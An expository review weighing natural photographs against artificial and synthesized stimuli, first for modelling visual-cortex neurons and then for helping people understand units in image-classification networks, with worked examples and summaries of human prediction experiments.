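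For a nonlinear unit the correction can fail badly. Suppose the photographs have two pixels each, with brightnesses, relative to the average, of (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, 2). Suppose also that the unit gives 1 when the first pixel exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so it responds 0, 0 and 1. The best linear fit, r = (x₂ + 1)/3, matches all three responses exactly but leaves out x₁. Showing the same photographs a thousand more times wouldn't help. An experimenter who could set the pixels separately would pair each value of the first with each value of the second, and would soon see that only the first affects the response.

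Real collections are larger and less contrived, but they present the same difficulty. To separate the neuron's preferences from the correlations in the images, the analyst has to assume what kind of computation the neuron performs, which is what the experiment was supposed to find out. Rust and Movshon therefore want researchers to build models from artificial stimuli and test them with natural images. If a model fails, they argue, the photographs won't show which mechanism is missing, so the next experiment must return to artificial stimuli. They make an exception for higher areas whose circuitry is unknown, where natural images may be the best or only way to begin.

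Part of their argument is weaker than it looks. They say nobody has shown a V1 response to natural stimuli that the new standard model can't capture, but they also say nobody can yet fit the whole model to a single cell, so nobody could have run the test. They concede that until someone can fit it, we won't know whether the failures on natural images come from known mechanisms or unknown ones.

### The case for natural stimuli

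Felsen and Dan start from the field's goal of explaining how neural circuits process what an animal encounters. Most ideas about sensory processing come from simple stimuli that vary in a few controlled ways, and such stimuli may not be enough to explain what the senses do in real life. Results from gratings may be correct but still reveal little about what a cell contributes to vision, as Lettvin's group suspected of results from spots.

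In slides for a book chapter with David Field, Olshausen estimated that about 85% of what V1 does remained unexplained. Electrodes tend to miss neurons with small pulses (5–10% of the population), neurons that seem not to respond to visual stimuli (another 5–10%) and neurons that rarely fire (50–60%). Allowing for overlap, he estimated that physiologists had adequately sampled about 40% of V1. Models explained 30–40% of the variation in those cells' responses, or about 14% of the total (0.4 × 0.35).

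The estimate is rough, and only some of it concerns the choice of stimulus, since showing photographs instead of bars doesn't help an electrode pick up small pulses. But the choice of stimulus also affects which neurons get recorded, because a neuron that never fires to bars looks unresponsive and the experimenter moves on to the next one. Olshausen also suspects that the division into simple and complex cells may partly result from testing neurons with bars of light.

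A later survey of the visual cortex in mice supports the worry about sampling. According to Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*, fewer than 10% of 60,000 neurons behaved as the textbook model predicts. About two-thirds of the rest responded reliably to something, but more selectively than the model allows, and the other third didn't respond reliably to anything in the experiment. Saskia de Vries, who co-led the study, told the Allen Institute that the earlier work wasn't a mistake, but that it described a very small fraction of cortical neurons. Mice see much less sharply than cats or monkeys, so the proportions may differ in the animals on which physiologists built the textbook model.

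Natural scenes also surround each object with other things, which affect how a neuron responds to it. Olshausen cites experiments in which Vinje and Gallant showed V1 neurons a film that imitated natural viewing. When they enlarged the film from one cell's receptive field to a circle four times as wide, an index of the cell's selectivity rose from 13% to 51%, and the information each pulse carried about the film rose from 0.18 to 0.67 bits. Across the cells they recorded, the wider film increased the information per pulse by a factor of 1.85 on average.

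Knierim and Van Essen had already found a similar effect with artificial stimuli in 1992. They surrounded a short bar with a texture of other bars, which reduced the responses of 122 V1 cells by 34% on average. In 41% of the cells, the reduction depended on the angle of the surrounding bars, and most of these cells fired more when the centre differed from its surroundings. But Knierim and Van Essen couldn't have calculated from their data how much the surroundings matter when they are natural, which the film showed.

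Snow, Coen-Cagli and Schwartz (2017) argue in *Adaptation in the visual cortex* that it is hard to predict from gratings how much the brain will adapt to a real scene. Adaptation is the influence of recent stimuli on the present response. After someone stares at a tilted grating, for example, a second grating appears tilted the other way. Natural images with a dominant orientation produce a weaker version of this illusion.

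Snow and colleagues also describe a discovery that is an exception to the record Rust and Movshon compiled in 2005. Coen-Cagli and colleagues derived a model of V1 from the statistics of photographs. It predicted that the region around a receptive field would suppress the cell more when the centre and surround of an image were statistically alike. Recordings of V1 neurons' responses to natural scenes supported this prediction. Earlier work with artificial stimuli had already established that surrounds suppress cells, but photographs helped to show when this suppression occurs.

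### A model built from noise, tested on films

The most direct way to compare the two kinds of stimuli is to fit a model to one and test it on the other. Olshausen's slides include such an experiment, which he carried out with Jonathan Baker, Shih-Cheng Yen and Charles Gray. They recorded from V1 in anaesthetized cats while showing them a flickering pattern with the statistics of noise, and estimated each cell's filter from its responses. They then used the filters to predict how the cells would respond to films, including scenes of animals and parts of *The Big Lebowski*, and compared the predictions with the recorded responses.

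If u(t) is the filter's output at time t, the predicted response was

r(t) = α f(u(t) + θ) + r₀,

where f(x) = xᵖ for positive x and 0 otherwise. The team adjusted α, θ, r₀ and p to match the film responses as closely as possible. The test was therefore generous, since only the filter had to carry over from noise to film.

Across the 20 cells shown in the slides, the correlation between the predicted and the actual response ranged from 0.03 to 0.79, with a median of 0.28, and exceeded 0.5 in only four cells. A correlation of 0.28 means the prediction accounts for about 8% of the variation in the response. These were also the favourable cases, because the team could include only cells for which the noise stimuli had produced a usable filter. Some of the unexplained variation must come from noise in the recordings, which no model could predict.

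The experiment shows that these filters predicted the cells' responses to films poorly. It doesn't show that noise was the wrong stimulus, because the model was also very simple, with a single filter and no contrast adjustment, adaptation or surround suppression. Rust and Movshon wrote that such failures may reflect only the limits of the models. They mention an attempt to fit a similar model directly to natural films, which also captured only a small fraction of the variation. If the same kind of model fails whichever stimuli it is fitted to, the model is probably at fault. Olshausen partly agrees, since he thinks a better model would have to include the activity of other cortical neurons recorded at the same time.

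### A model built from photographs, tested on stripes

The reverse test has also gone badly. Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, studied a model of human vision that imitates the stages from the retina to V1. Earlier work had tuned it on a database of photographs with various kinds of damage, such as noise and compression errors, which people had rated by how visible the damage was. The model's last stage splits the image into bands, from coarse to fine detail and by orientation. It then divides each response by the activity of its neighbours, a step known as *divisive normalization*. In a simple form,

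r = e / (b + n),

where e is the unit's own input, n is the weighted activity of the neighbours and b is a constant. With e = 10 and b = 5, the response is 1 when n = 5 but only 0.5 when n = 15. The damage is therefore harder to see in a busy part of a photograph than on a plain wall.

The tuned model matched people's ratings well. Martinez-Garcia and colleagues then tested it on coarse vertical stripes and fine horizontal stripes, on backgrounds that were also coarse or fine. People find the coarse stripes harder to see on a coarse background than on a fine one, and the fine stripes harder to see on a fine background. Similarly, a background suppresses a V1 neuron's response more when it resembles the test pattern. The model did not reproduce this basic pattern.

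The database contains many examples of damage in busy regions, but it doesn't systematically pair each kind of detail with each kind of background, so the fitting procedure did little to ensure that the model handled these combinations correctly. The stripes made the fault easier to detect and also to locate, because each pattern activates mainly one known band of the model. This let Martinez-Garcia and colleagues adjust a modified version by hand until its responses had the right form. They found that the usual weights on neighbouring units needed an extra factor that favours fine detail.

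The corrected model remained competitive on the photographs, so two models that differ on a basic fact about vision did comparably well on a large natural database. The ratings alone gave little reason to prefer either. This supports Rust and Movshon's view that natural images are better for testing models than for building them, but suggests that they aren't a sufficient test. However, the example concerns people's judgements rather than recorded neurons. The team also tuned the second model on the stripes, so its success with them isn't independent evidence that it is right.

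### Images fitted to the neuron

Synthesized images don't fit clearly into either class. They are artificial and made by a procedure the experimenter knows, but the neuron's own responses determine what they show, either directly or through a digital twin. Synthesis can therefore find images in the small region of image space where a selective neuron responds, which noise rarely reaches, and it isn't limited to existing photographs. Three studies from 2019 made this practical in living animals.

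Carlos Ponce and colleagues studied the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, near the top of the visual hierarchy, using the loop of generator, neuron and genetic algorithm that Xiao and Kreiman later tested on network units. Victor cites the experiment as evidence that synthesized images can drive neurons deep in the visual system better than natural ones. He describes such images as containing recognizable, naturalistic features, although people can't name what they show. The size of the advantage depends on which photographs the experimenter uses for comparison. A larger collection would probably have narrowed the gap, though Xiao and Kreiman's simulations suggest it might not have closed it.

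In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network model to predict how V4 neurons would respond to images, synthesized images to increase that activity, and showed them to monkeys. The images drove the neurons outside the range of activity that natural images had evoked. Such images also test the model, because it has to predict responses to images quite unlike natural photographs. Victor considers them particularly incisive tests for this reason, and notes that other researchers have since used synthesized images to reveal substantial discrepancies between real V4 neurons and the models.

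Walker and colleagues found that the most exciting images evoked stronger responses in mice than the control stimuli did. This result matters to the older debate because the neurons were in V1, the area that Rust and Movshon thought artificial stimuli had largely explained. The usual template for a V1 filter is a *Gabor patch*, a small set of stripes that fades out towards its edges. Many of the most exciting images had more complicated structure, of kinds common in natural scenes. Because the experiment used mice, it doesn't show that the textbook model is wrong about cats or monkeys.

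All three studies compared responses near the maximum. They show that synthesized images are good for finding strong stimuli, the exploratory role that Rust and Movshon had been willing to give to natural images. Modeling the whole tuning function takes more than finding strong stimuli, and most researchers still use simple ones. In announcing the Vision Sciences Society symposium *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology*, the organizers complain that the vast majority of experiments still use very artificial stimuli and tasks. Movshon, one of the speakers, continued to argue for artifice.

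### Is the gap as wide as it looks?

In September 2026, Victor argued that natural and artificial stimuli have more in common than either side assumes. The advantage of gratings and noise is that we know their mathematical properties. Natural images come from physical objects reflecting light, and this process also heavily constrains their statistics. He thinks we haven't worked out most of the constraints. Sines and cosines would have looked as awkward as natural images do now to someone who knew only polynomials and had to calculate the motion of a weight on a spring step by step. Yet that person could have proved from the equation of motion that the solutions repeat, and could have used this fact without a formula for them.

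His best example is the frequency spectrum of natural scenes. In photographs, the power at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f². If someone takes a step forward, nearby objects pass out of view and distant ones look larger, but the result is still an ordinary scene, so the average statistics shouldn't change. Only the 1/f² spectrum meets this condition. The total power between f and 2f is

∫ (1/f²) 2πf df = 2π ln 2,

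which doesn't depend on f. Each doubling of frequency contains the same power, so enlarging everything moves detail from one band to the next and leaves the totals as they were. Here a property of natural images follows from how scenes are arranged, and nobody has to model any particular scene.

But this property is only a small part of what makes an image natural. Victor points out that images constrained only to have a 1/f² spectrum don't look natural at all. He is encouraged by a finding that as few as 16 variables can capture a wide range of naturalistic textures. But textures are much simpler than scenes with objects, and nobody has derived a comparable description for scenes.

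Victor places computer-generated images between the two classes because the rules that produce them are simpler than the physical world. This is clearly true of some, such as the textures his laboratory makes, which are as random as possible given a few local rules. This property follows from the procedure, and it has allowed researchers to relate how well people see the textures to the statistics of natural images. In contrast, an experimenter can inspect the rules of a generator network trained on photographs only as a long list of connection strengths, and Victor acknowledges that the mathematical properties of images from some generative procedures are less clear. Wang and Ponce also found that two generators produced quite different images for the same site. An experimenter can use either image to drive the neuron, but neither generator provides the known statistics that make noise useful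 for analysis.

The tests on films and stripes only partly support Victor's argument. The film experiment fits it fairly well, since an inadequate model can explain the failure without any deep difference between films and noise. The stripes are harder to reconcile with it. Even if we had a complete mathematical description of natural images, some combinations of pattern and background would still be rare in them, and a model fitted to photographs would have little data on those combinations. Better statistics would make it easier to identify these combinations, correct for the correlations in photographs, and design artificial stimuli that resemble photographs. But to separate two features that usually occur together in nature, researchers would still have to synthesize images in which they don't.

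## Do people understand network units better from natural or synthesized images?

An image can drive a unit strongly without helping people see what the unit responds to. It is easier to test whether people understand the images with networks than with brains, because an experimenter can compute a unit's response to any photograph and compare people's predictions with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, defines the usefulness of an explanation in this way:

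utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | without explanation).

If people pick the correct photograph from a pair 50% of the time by guessing and 80% of the time after seeing an explanation, the explanation's utility is 0.3.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran what they describe as the first test of how well people can predict the activations of units inside a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated one channel, nine that activated it least, and two new photographs, one from each extreme of the channel's responses. They chose the photograph that they thought activated the channel strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the answer.

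The nine-image sets, or *references*, were either natural exemplars or images synthesized with the method from *Feature Visualization*, including its diversity term. A third condition had no references. The network was GoogLeNet, which earlier work on feature visualization had mostly used. The experiment covered 45 of its channels, five from each of nine layers. Each channel's response was its activation averaged over all positions in the image. All ten participants had some familiarity with such networks.

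Participants chose correctly 92 ± 2% of the time with photographs and 82 ± 4% with synthesized images (± two standard errors). Without reference images, they were correct close to 50% of the time. The synthesized images therefore had a utility of about 0.32, compared with about 0.42 for the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. Participants were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Photographs did better in most of the layers.

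A second experiment tested ten experts and 13 lay people. The experimenter told the lay people that the strongly activating images were the "favorite images" of a computer program. The lay people did about as well as the experts, and both groups did better with photographs than with synthesized images. This experiment also varied how many reference images people saw.

| Participants and references | Natural exemplars | Synthesized images | No references |
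|---|---|---|---|
| 10 experts; nine strong and nine weak images | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% | close to 50% |
| 23 experts and lay people; nine strong and nine weak images | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% | not tested |
| The same 23 people; one strong image | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% | not tested |

Publications often show just one synthesized image per unit, and with one image people were only about 14 points above chance. (The abstract gives 65% for the single synthesized image.) Adding more images or weakly activating ones helped in both conditions, but more with photographs. With the full display, the gap between photographs and synthesized images was ten points in the first experiment and 19 in the second. The experiments used different channels and mostly different kinds of participants, so it isn't clear why the synthesized images did so much worse in the second.

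Critics had suspected that published visualizations come from unusually clear units. To test this, Borowski and colleagues chose nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment by hand because their visualizations looked interpretable. People did slightly better on these than on the randomly chosen channels, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for either kind of reference image. With only nine hand-picked channels, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

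Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthesized images were, and a few found them exhausting to interpret. Four said their gut feeling was more reliable than thinking it over. When Borowski and colleagues looked at the images, they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer. People can apparently predict a unit's response from its images without being able to say what the unit detects.

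One objection is that the test favours photographs, because the images people had to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations of networks are mainly supposed to explain behaviour on natural inputs, so that is the right thing to test. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't address a related problem. Suppose a unit responds to water, and its natural exemplars all show fish in water. The more activating of the two new photographs will probably show fish as well, so someone who thinks the unit detects fish will still choose correctly. A high score shows that people can predict the unit's response to typical photographs, but not that they know what causes it.

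### Hiding part of a photograph

The main advantage that Chris Olah and colleagues claimed for synthesized images in *Feature Visualization* is that they show what causes a response. If people can learn the cause from synthesized images, they should be good at predicting what happens when an experimenter removes it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

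They started with photographs that strongly activate a unit, again a channel of GoogLeNet. They made two copies of each photograph and covered part of each copy with a 90-by-90-pixel square in the average colour of the pixels underneath. They placed the square where it made the activation lowest in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. The participant had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' heads, for example, that is the copy in which the head is visible.

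The experiment had five conditions, with 50 crowd workers in each. Depending on the condition, participants saw nine synthesized images, nine natural exemplars, a mixture of both, photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch, or no reference images. Each participant judged 18 units from nine layers.

People were right 68 ± 4% of the time with synthesized images (67% in the body of the article), 66 to 67% with the other kinds of reference, and 60 ± 3% with no reference. All four kinds of reference were significantly better than none, but no kind was significantly better than another. The utility of the synthesized images was about 0.08, a quarter of what it had been in the first test.

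People needed the references even less than that suggests. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered would have been right 63% of the time, and so would always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer region. Neither rule uses any information about the unit. The two lead researchers also took the test, to estimate the best score a careful person could achieve, and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd workers.

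These results count against the claim that people learn causes better from synthesized images, at least with this recipe and this network. The ranges are too wide to rule out a difference of a few points, but a ten-point advantage like the one photographs had in the first test would probably have shown up. The test was also crude, because a large square may cover parts of several features, or only part of the relevant one. People did better when the two squares' effects on the unit differed more. They did no better with blurred photographs, even though these references directly marked the patch that mattered. Perhaps the hard part was recognizing the same feature in a new photograph, which would make it difficult for any kind of reference to give an advantage.

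### Larger and newer networks

Both tests used GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. There were reasons to hope that people would find larger networks easier to understand. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, and a larger network has more units, so it may not need to use one unit for several purposes.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test with two photographs on nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled photographs, while others were first trained on 400 million captioned images. The researchers chose at least 84 units at random from each network, and about 30 people judged each unit. Excluding careless participants left about 76,000 responses.

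None of the networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet. With natural exemplars, people scored about 80% for all of them, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. People scored slightly lower on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers, than on GoogLeNet. Networks that classified photographs more accurately didn't have units that were easier to understand, and with synthesized images, people's scores tended to fall as the networks' accuracy rose.

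Photographs helped people more than synthesized images did in every network where the researchers compared them. The researchers didn't synthesize images for the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to do so. For the other networks, they used a recipe developed for GoogLeNet, and they kept the images comparable by stopping each search according to how strongly the image activated the unit. Synthesized images were clearly more helpful for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, which supports the idea that such training reduces the meaningless patterns in the images. Photographs were still far more helpful, though.

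The most worrying result is that people did much worse after a small change in the test. Until then, they had chosen between the most extreme photographs in the whole collection. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the references but took the photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's responses. A photograph at that percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of the others do, yet scores fell sharply with natural exemplars and nearly to chance with synthesized images. With natural exemplars, they also tested the 95th and 85th percentiles, and scores fell further. Units that people had understood well in the easy version often lost that advantage in the harder ones.

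They considered whether the harder version was unfair. If a unit's responses formed separate clusters, the references and the new photographs might show different behaviour. They found a single cluster that tapers off smoothly, and concluded that the harder photographs probably involve the same behaviour. However, the distribution contains only response strengths, and two unrelated kinds of photograph could activate a unit to similar degrees and still form one smooth cluster. It is therefore hard to tell whether people misunderstood the feature or whether the photographs that activated the unit most strongly showed only one of several features.

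### Replacing the participants with a program

Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would require over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Two groups therefore wrote programs to take the test in people's place. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes one that uses natural exemplars, on the grounds that synthesized images had consistently scored lower with people. (This is slightly too strong, since the occlusion test found no difference.)

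Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed the other. Their program measures the similarity of two images with DreamSim, a network trained to match people's judgements of how alike images look. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating references, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two photographs to choose between. If s(q, E) is the average similarity of photograph q to the references E, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

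p = σ(α[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and α is a constant that sets how confident the program is. For example, suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The bracket is then 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.4, and with α = 5 the probability is σ(2), or about 0.88. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

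The researchers set α using 5% of the units that people had judged. Across networks, the program's average scores had a correlation of 0.98 with people's. Across individual units, the correlation was 0.80, close to the researchers' estimate of 0.82 for the maximum possible given the noise in the human scores. They then used the program to select the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each of two networks, from units that nobody had tested. When 236 new participants took the test, they did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones.

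They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate classifiers tended to have units that were harder to understand, which suggests that the earlier finding wasn't specific to the nine networks.

The program only compares how alike the images look, without any information about what the unit detects. Since it reproduces people's scores so closely, people may mostly be doing the same thing in the original test, and a unit may score highly because its strongest photographs look alike. This would explain why photographs have an advantage, since they look more like other photographs, and why scores fall for less extreme photographs, which look less like the references. But the correlations don't prove that people use this strategy, because a unit whose photographs look alike may also be one that people understand.

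### Do better synthesis methods help?

One objection to these results is that the synthesized images were poor. All three human comparisons used a method from 2017, and MACO and VITAL have since produced images that are easier to recognize. Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with other synthesis methods in a three-part study with 58 participants.

1. Participants saw the name of a class and rated from 1 to 5 how well each synthesized image represented it.
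2. They saw image patches that strongly activate an internal unit and rated how well each synthesized image matched them.
3. They saw a synthesized image of a class without its name, and described it in a word or a short phrase. A program then measured how close the description was in meaning to the name.

VITAL did best in all three parts, and its images received ratings of 4 or 5 far more often than other methods' images. The third part is the most informative because participants had no hint of what the image should show. There, the median similarity to the correct name was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for MACO or DeepInversion, another method for synthesizing images of classes.

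But none of these tasks required people to predict how a unit would respond. The first and third show that people can recognize the class. A network might recognize a class partly by its usual background, and an image of only the object would then do well in the study while leaving out part of what the unit uses. In the second task, people judged the synthesized images against natural exemplars. VITAL matches its images to the activations of such exemplars, so it should have an advantage. A good rating shows that an image resembles the exemplars, but it can't show that people learn more from the image than from the exemplars.

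A second study, with 42 participants, was more like the earlier tests because it followed the occlusion procedure. For nine internal units of ResNet-50, people were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the older Fourier method. For four class units, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100%, MACO 93% and the Fourier method 90%. Judging by these percentages, there were probably 42 answers per method for the class units, in which case VITAL beat MACO by three answers. All these scores are far above the 68% in the 2021 study, so the questions were probably easier, and comparing the figures directly would be misleading.

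Görgün and colleagues' results are good evidence that VITAL's images are more understandable than older synthesized images. However, they didn't report a condition with natural exemplars, or one with no references, in either study. They therefore didn't repeat Borowski and colleagues' comparison, and it remains unknown whether VITAL's images would help people as much as photographs do.

### Driving a unit and explaining it

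In the experiments by Borowski and colleagues, the synthesized images almost always activated the units about ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars, yet people predicted the units' responses less well with them. This is possible because the strongest image corresponds only to the peak of a unit's tuning. To choose between two photographs, a person needs to know how the response varies among photographs, which may all activate the unit far less than that image does.

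For example, let x₁ be the amount of fur in an image and x₂ the amount of some fine pattern that photographs rarely contain. Suppose that a unit's response is

r = max(x₁, 5x₂),

and that the search allows any image with x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. The best image is (0, 1), which contains only the fine pattern and evokes a response of 5. Now suppose that in photographs x₁ goes up to 0.9, but x₂ never exceeds 0.05. The best photograph shows a lot of fur and evokes a response of 0.9, and the fine pattern alone never contributes more than 0.25.

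Someone then has to choose which of two photographs, (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.05), activates the unit more. The responses are 0.8 and 0.25. A person who has seen the best photograph will look for fur and choose correctly, while a person who has seen the synthesized image will look for the fine pattern and choose wrongly, even though the synthesized image activated the unit more than five times as strongly as the best photograph. The synthesized image correctly shows something that the best photograph doesn't, but it doesn't help with this choice.

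Real units are far more complicated, but an observation by Borowski and colleagues fits this account. To make the two kinds of reference more comparable, they tried stopping the synthesis as soon as the image activated the unit as strongly as photographs do. The resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful, so the units could respond just as strongly to faint patterns that people can't interpret. Even when continuing the synthesis adds recognizable shapes, a person can't tell how much of the response is due to the shapes and how much to the patterns. The network may also process synthesized images differently from photographs, which would make the synthesized images an even less reliable guide.

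People's familiarity with photographs may also matter. In the occlusion test, participants who had seen synthesized images agreed with one another less than those who had seen photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that familiarity leads people to pick out the same information in photographs more consistently.

Synthesized images don't always activate a unit more than photographs do. Görgün and colleagues compared synthesized images for 90 internal units of ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. Images from the Fourier method and MACO activated the units less, on average, than these photographs did. A randomly chosen MACO image activated the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from the top 50 only about 26% of the time. For VITAL the figure was about 56%, although VITAL isn't designed to maximize the response. The weaker images could be due to constraints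 on the search or to a search that ended at a poor local peak. The tenfold advantage that Borowski and colleagues found for synthesized images on GoogLeNet may not apply to other networks and methods.

Synthesized images should be most useful when a collection has no photographs of what a unit responds to, or when its photographs always show that thing with something else, as with the fish and the water. To test this, researchers would have to ask people to choose between images that separate the two, such as a fish on a plate and an empty pond. The occlusion test partly separated them, but a square that covers a fish also covers some of the water around it.

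## Can a synthesized image mislead?

People predict the responses of network units less well from synthesized images than from photographs. Part of the reason may be that a synthesized image can give a false impression of a unit even when the search succeeds. The image may be unlike any input the system ever receives. Its recognizable content may come from the *prior*, the penalty, constraint or generator that keeps the image looking natural. Or, when a digital twin stands in for a neuron, the image that maximizes the twin's response may not maximize the neuron's.

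### Inputs the system never meets

Suppose that a unit's inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and that its response has two triangular peaks. The broad peak starts at 0.1, reaches a response of 4 at 0.3 and ends at 0.5. The narrow peak starts at 0.89, reaches 10 at 0.9 and ends at 0.91. If all photographs lie below 0.6, the unit responds only to those within the broad peak. Its preferred stimulus is still 0.9, and someone who knows only this can't tell that the broad peak exists.

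If the search averages the response over random shifts of up to 0.05 in either direction, the narrow peak averages at most 1 and the broad one 3.5, so the best input becomes 0.3. The constraint gives a more useful answer here, but only because the shifts are wider than the peak that doesn't matter. The same shifts would also hide a narrow peak that lay among the photographs.

The synthesized images that Borowski and colleagues used activated units far more strongly than photographs did, but this could be simply because they exaggerate what photographs contain. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated this by comparing how a network processes the two kinds of image. If a synthesized image of a cat shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate much the same units in the intermediate layers as a photograph of a cat.

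They used Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet) and synthesized images for units in its last layer, because each of these units stands for one known class. They picked ten classes at random and made ten images for each with the standard recipe. For pairs of images, they then compared the activations in each layer using Spearman's correlation, which ranks the activations caused by each image and measures how well the two rankings agree. Two photographs of the same class gave the highest agreement one could hope for, and two photographs of different classes gave the baseline. The score for synthesized images was

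(c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀),

where c is the correlation between a synthesized image and a photograph of its class, c₁ the correlation within a class and c₀ the correlation between classes. If these were 0.35, 0.5 and 0.3, for example, the score would be 0.05/0.2 = 0.25.

In the first two thirds of the network, the score was roughly zero, meaning that a synthesized cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of a pizza is. The score rose in the last third. Some rise was expected, because the images were synthesized to activate the right class unit at the end of the network. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that similar activations in late layers may have arisen in different ways.

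To test whether the synthesized images failed just because they were unfamiliar, the team recomputed the baselines with two other collections of photographs. One has the same classes as ImageNet but is somewhat harder for networks, and the other, NINCO, contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other much more than synthesized images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So either unfamiliarity isn't the cause, or synthesized images are much further from ordinary photographs than the NINCO photographs are.

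Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, which covers only class units in one network and one synthesis method. Their test also compares activations position by position, so an image filled with copies of a cat's eye could score poorly even if the unit depends on cats' eyes. Still, the results give little reason to think that the network processes synthesized images the same way as photographs.

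One way to keep an image on that route is to start from a photograph. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a search for

x* = arg max [r(x) − λ‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖],

where x₀ is the photograph, h(x) is the list of activations in an early layer, and λ sets the price of moving away from the photograph. The program also applies the same random transformations to both images. With λ at zero, the images drifted towards something like ordinary feature visualizations. With a suitable λ, their paths resembled those of photographs of the class, and on average even more closely than the photographs' paths resembled one another. Part of this success is built in, since the penalty holds an early layer close to its natural activations, but the penalty alone doesn't explain why the images did better than photographs.

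Even so, an image that passes the test can mislead. When the researchers accentuated the classes that a photograph of an iguana suppressed most, the search added school-bus features to the iguana. A viewer could easily conclude that the original photograph had activated the school-bus class, when it had suppressed it. *Feature Accentuation* recommends covering the parts of the image that contributed little to the original response. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, so the image synthesized for a unit that responds only to grass might be a realistic picture of a cow on grass. The picture would pass the test, and viewers would probably take the unit for a cow detector.

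### Predicting other responses from the maximum

A better method might find images that avoid these problems. Geirhos and colleagues asked what even a perfect search could guarantee. They assumed that an observer knows the inputs that produce a unit's largest and smallest responses, and knows both responses. Whether the observer can then predict the response to any other input depends on what else the observer knows about the unit.

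| What the observer knows about the unit | Guaranteed prediction to any chosen accuracy? | Guaranteed to tell whether a response is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a trained network | No | No |
| It is made of straight pieces, or only ever rises, or is convex (curves upwards) | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
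| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A simplified version of their proof needs only two functions, whose responses increase throughout from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. The first climbs slowly to 0.1 at x = 0.5 and then steeply, while the second climbs steeply to 0.9 and then slowly. Their extremes are identical, so an observer who knows only the extremes must make the same prediction for both at x = 0.5, and will be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. Someone who always guessed 0.5, without knowing the extremes, would never be wrong by more than 0.5. Knowing the extremes therefore reduces the worst-case error by at most 0.1, and sharper bends shrink that reduction toward zero.

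Knowing that the unit belongs to a successfully trained network doesn't help, because a large enough network can compute either function, and each function is the best possible fit to some set of training data. A limit on how fast the response can change would help. If the response could rise by no more than 1 per unit of x, it would have to follow a straight line from 0 to 1, and the observer would know the whole function. With a limit of 2, the response at the midpoint could already be anything from 0 to 1. Ordinary image classifiers are far from having such a low limit, since adversarial examples can change their output with alterations too small to see.

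The result for linear units with several inputs may seem to contradict the earlier two-pixel example, in which the best input revealed both weights. But that search limited the length of the image, and the proof limits each pixel separately. With pixels between 0 and 1, the units

r = 0.9x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.1 and r = 0.1x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 0.9

both have their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1). At (1, 1), the first responds 0.9 and the second 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable penalty on the image could make linear units predictable again.

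These worst-case results show that for every unit an observer predicts correctly, there is another with the same extremes that the observer would get wrong. They don't show how often training produces units that mislead observers. People in the experiments by Borowski and colleagues did much better than chance with synthesized images, so their guesses are evidently right for many real units. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because an observer still can't know in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. They leave open whether training on photographs favours units that people predict correctly, but they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn.

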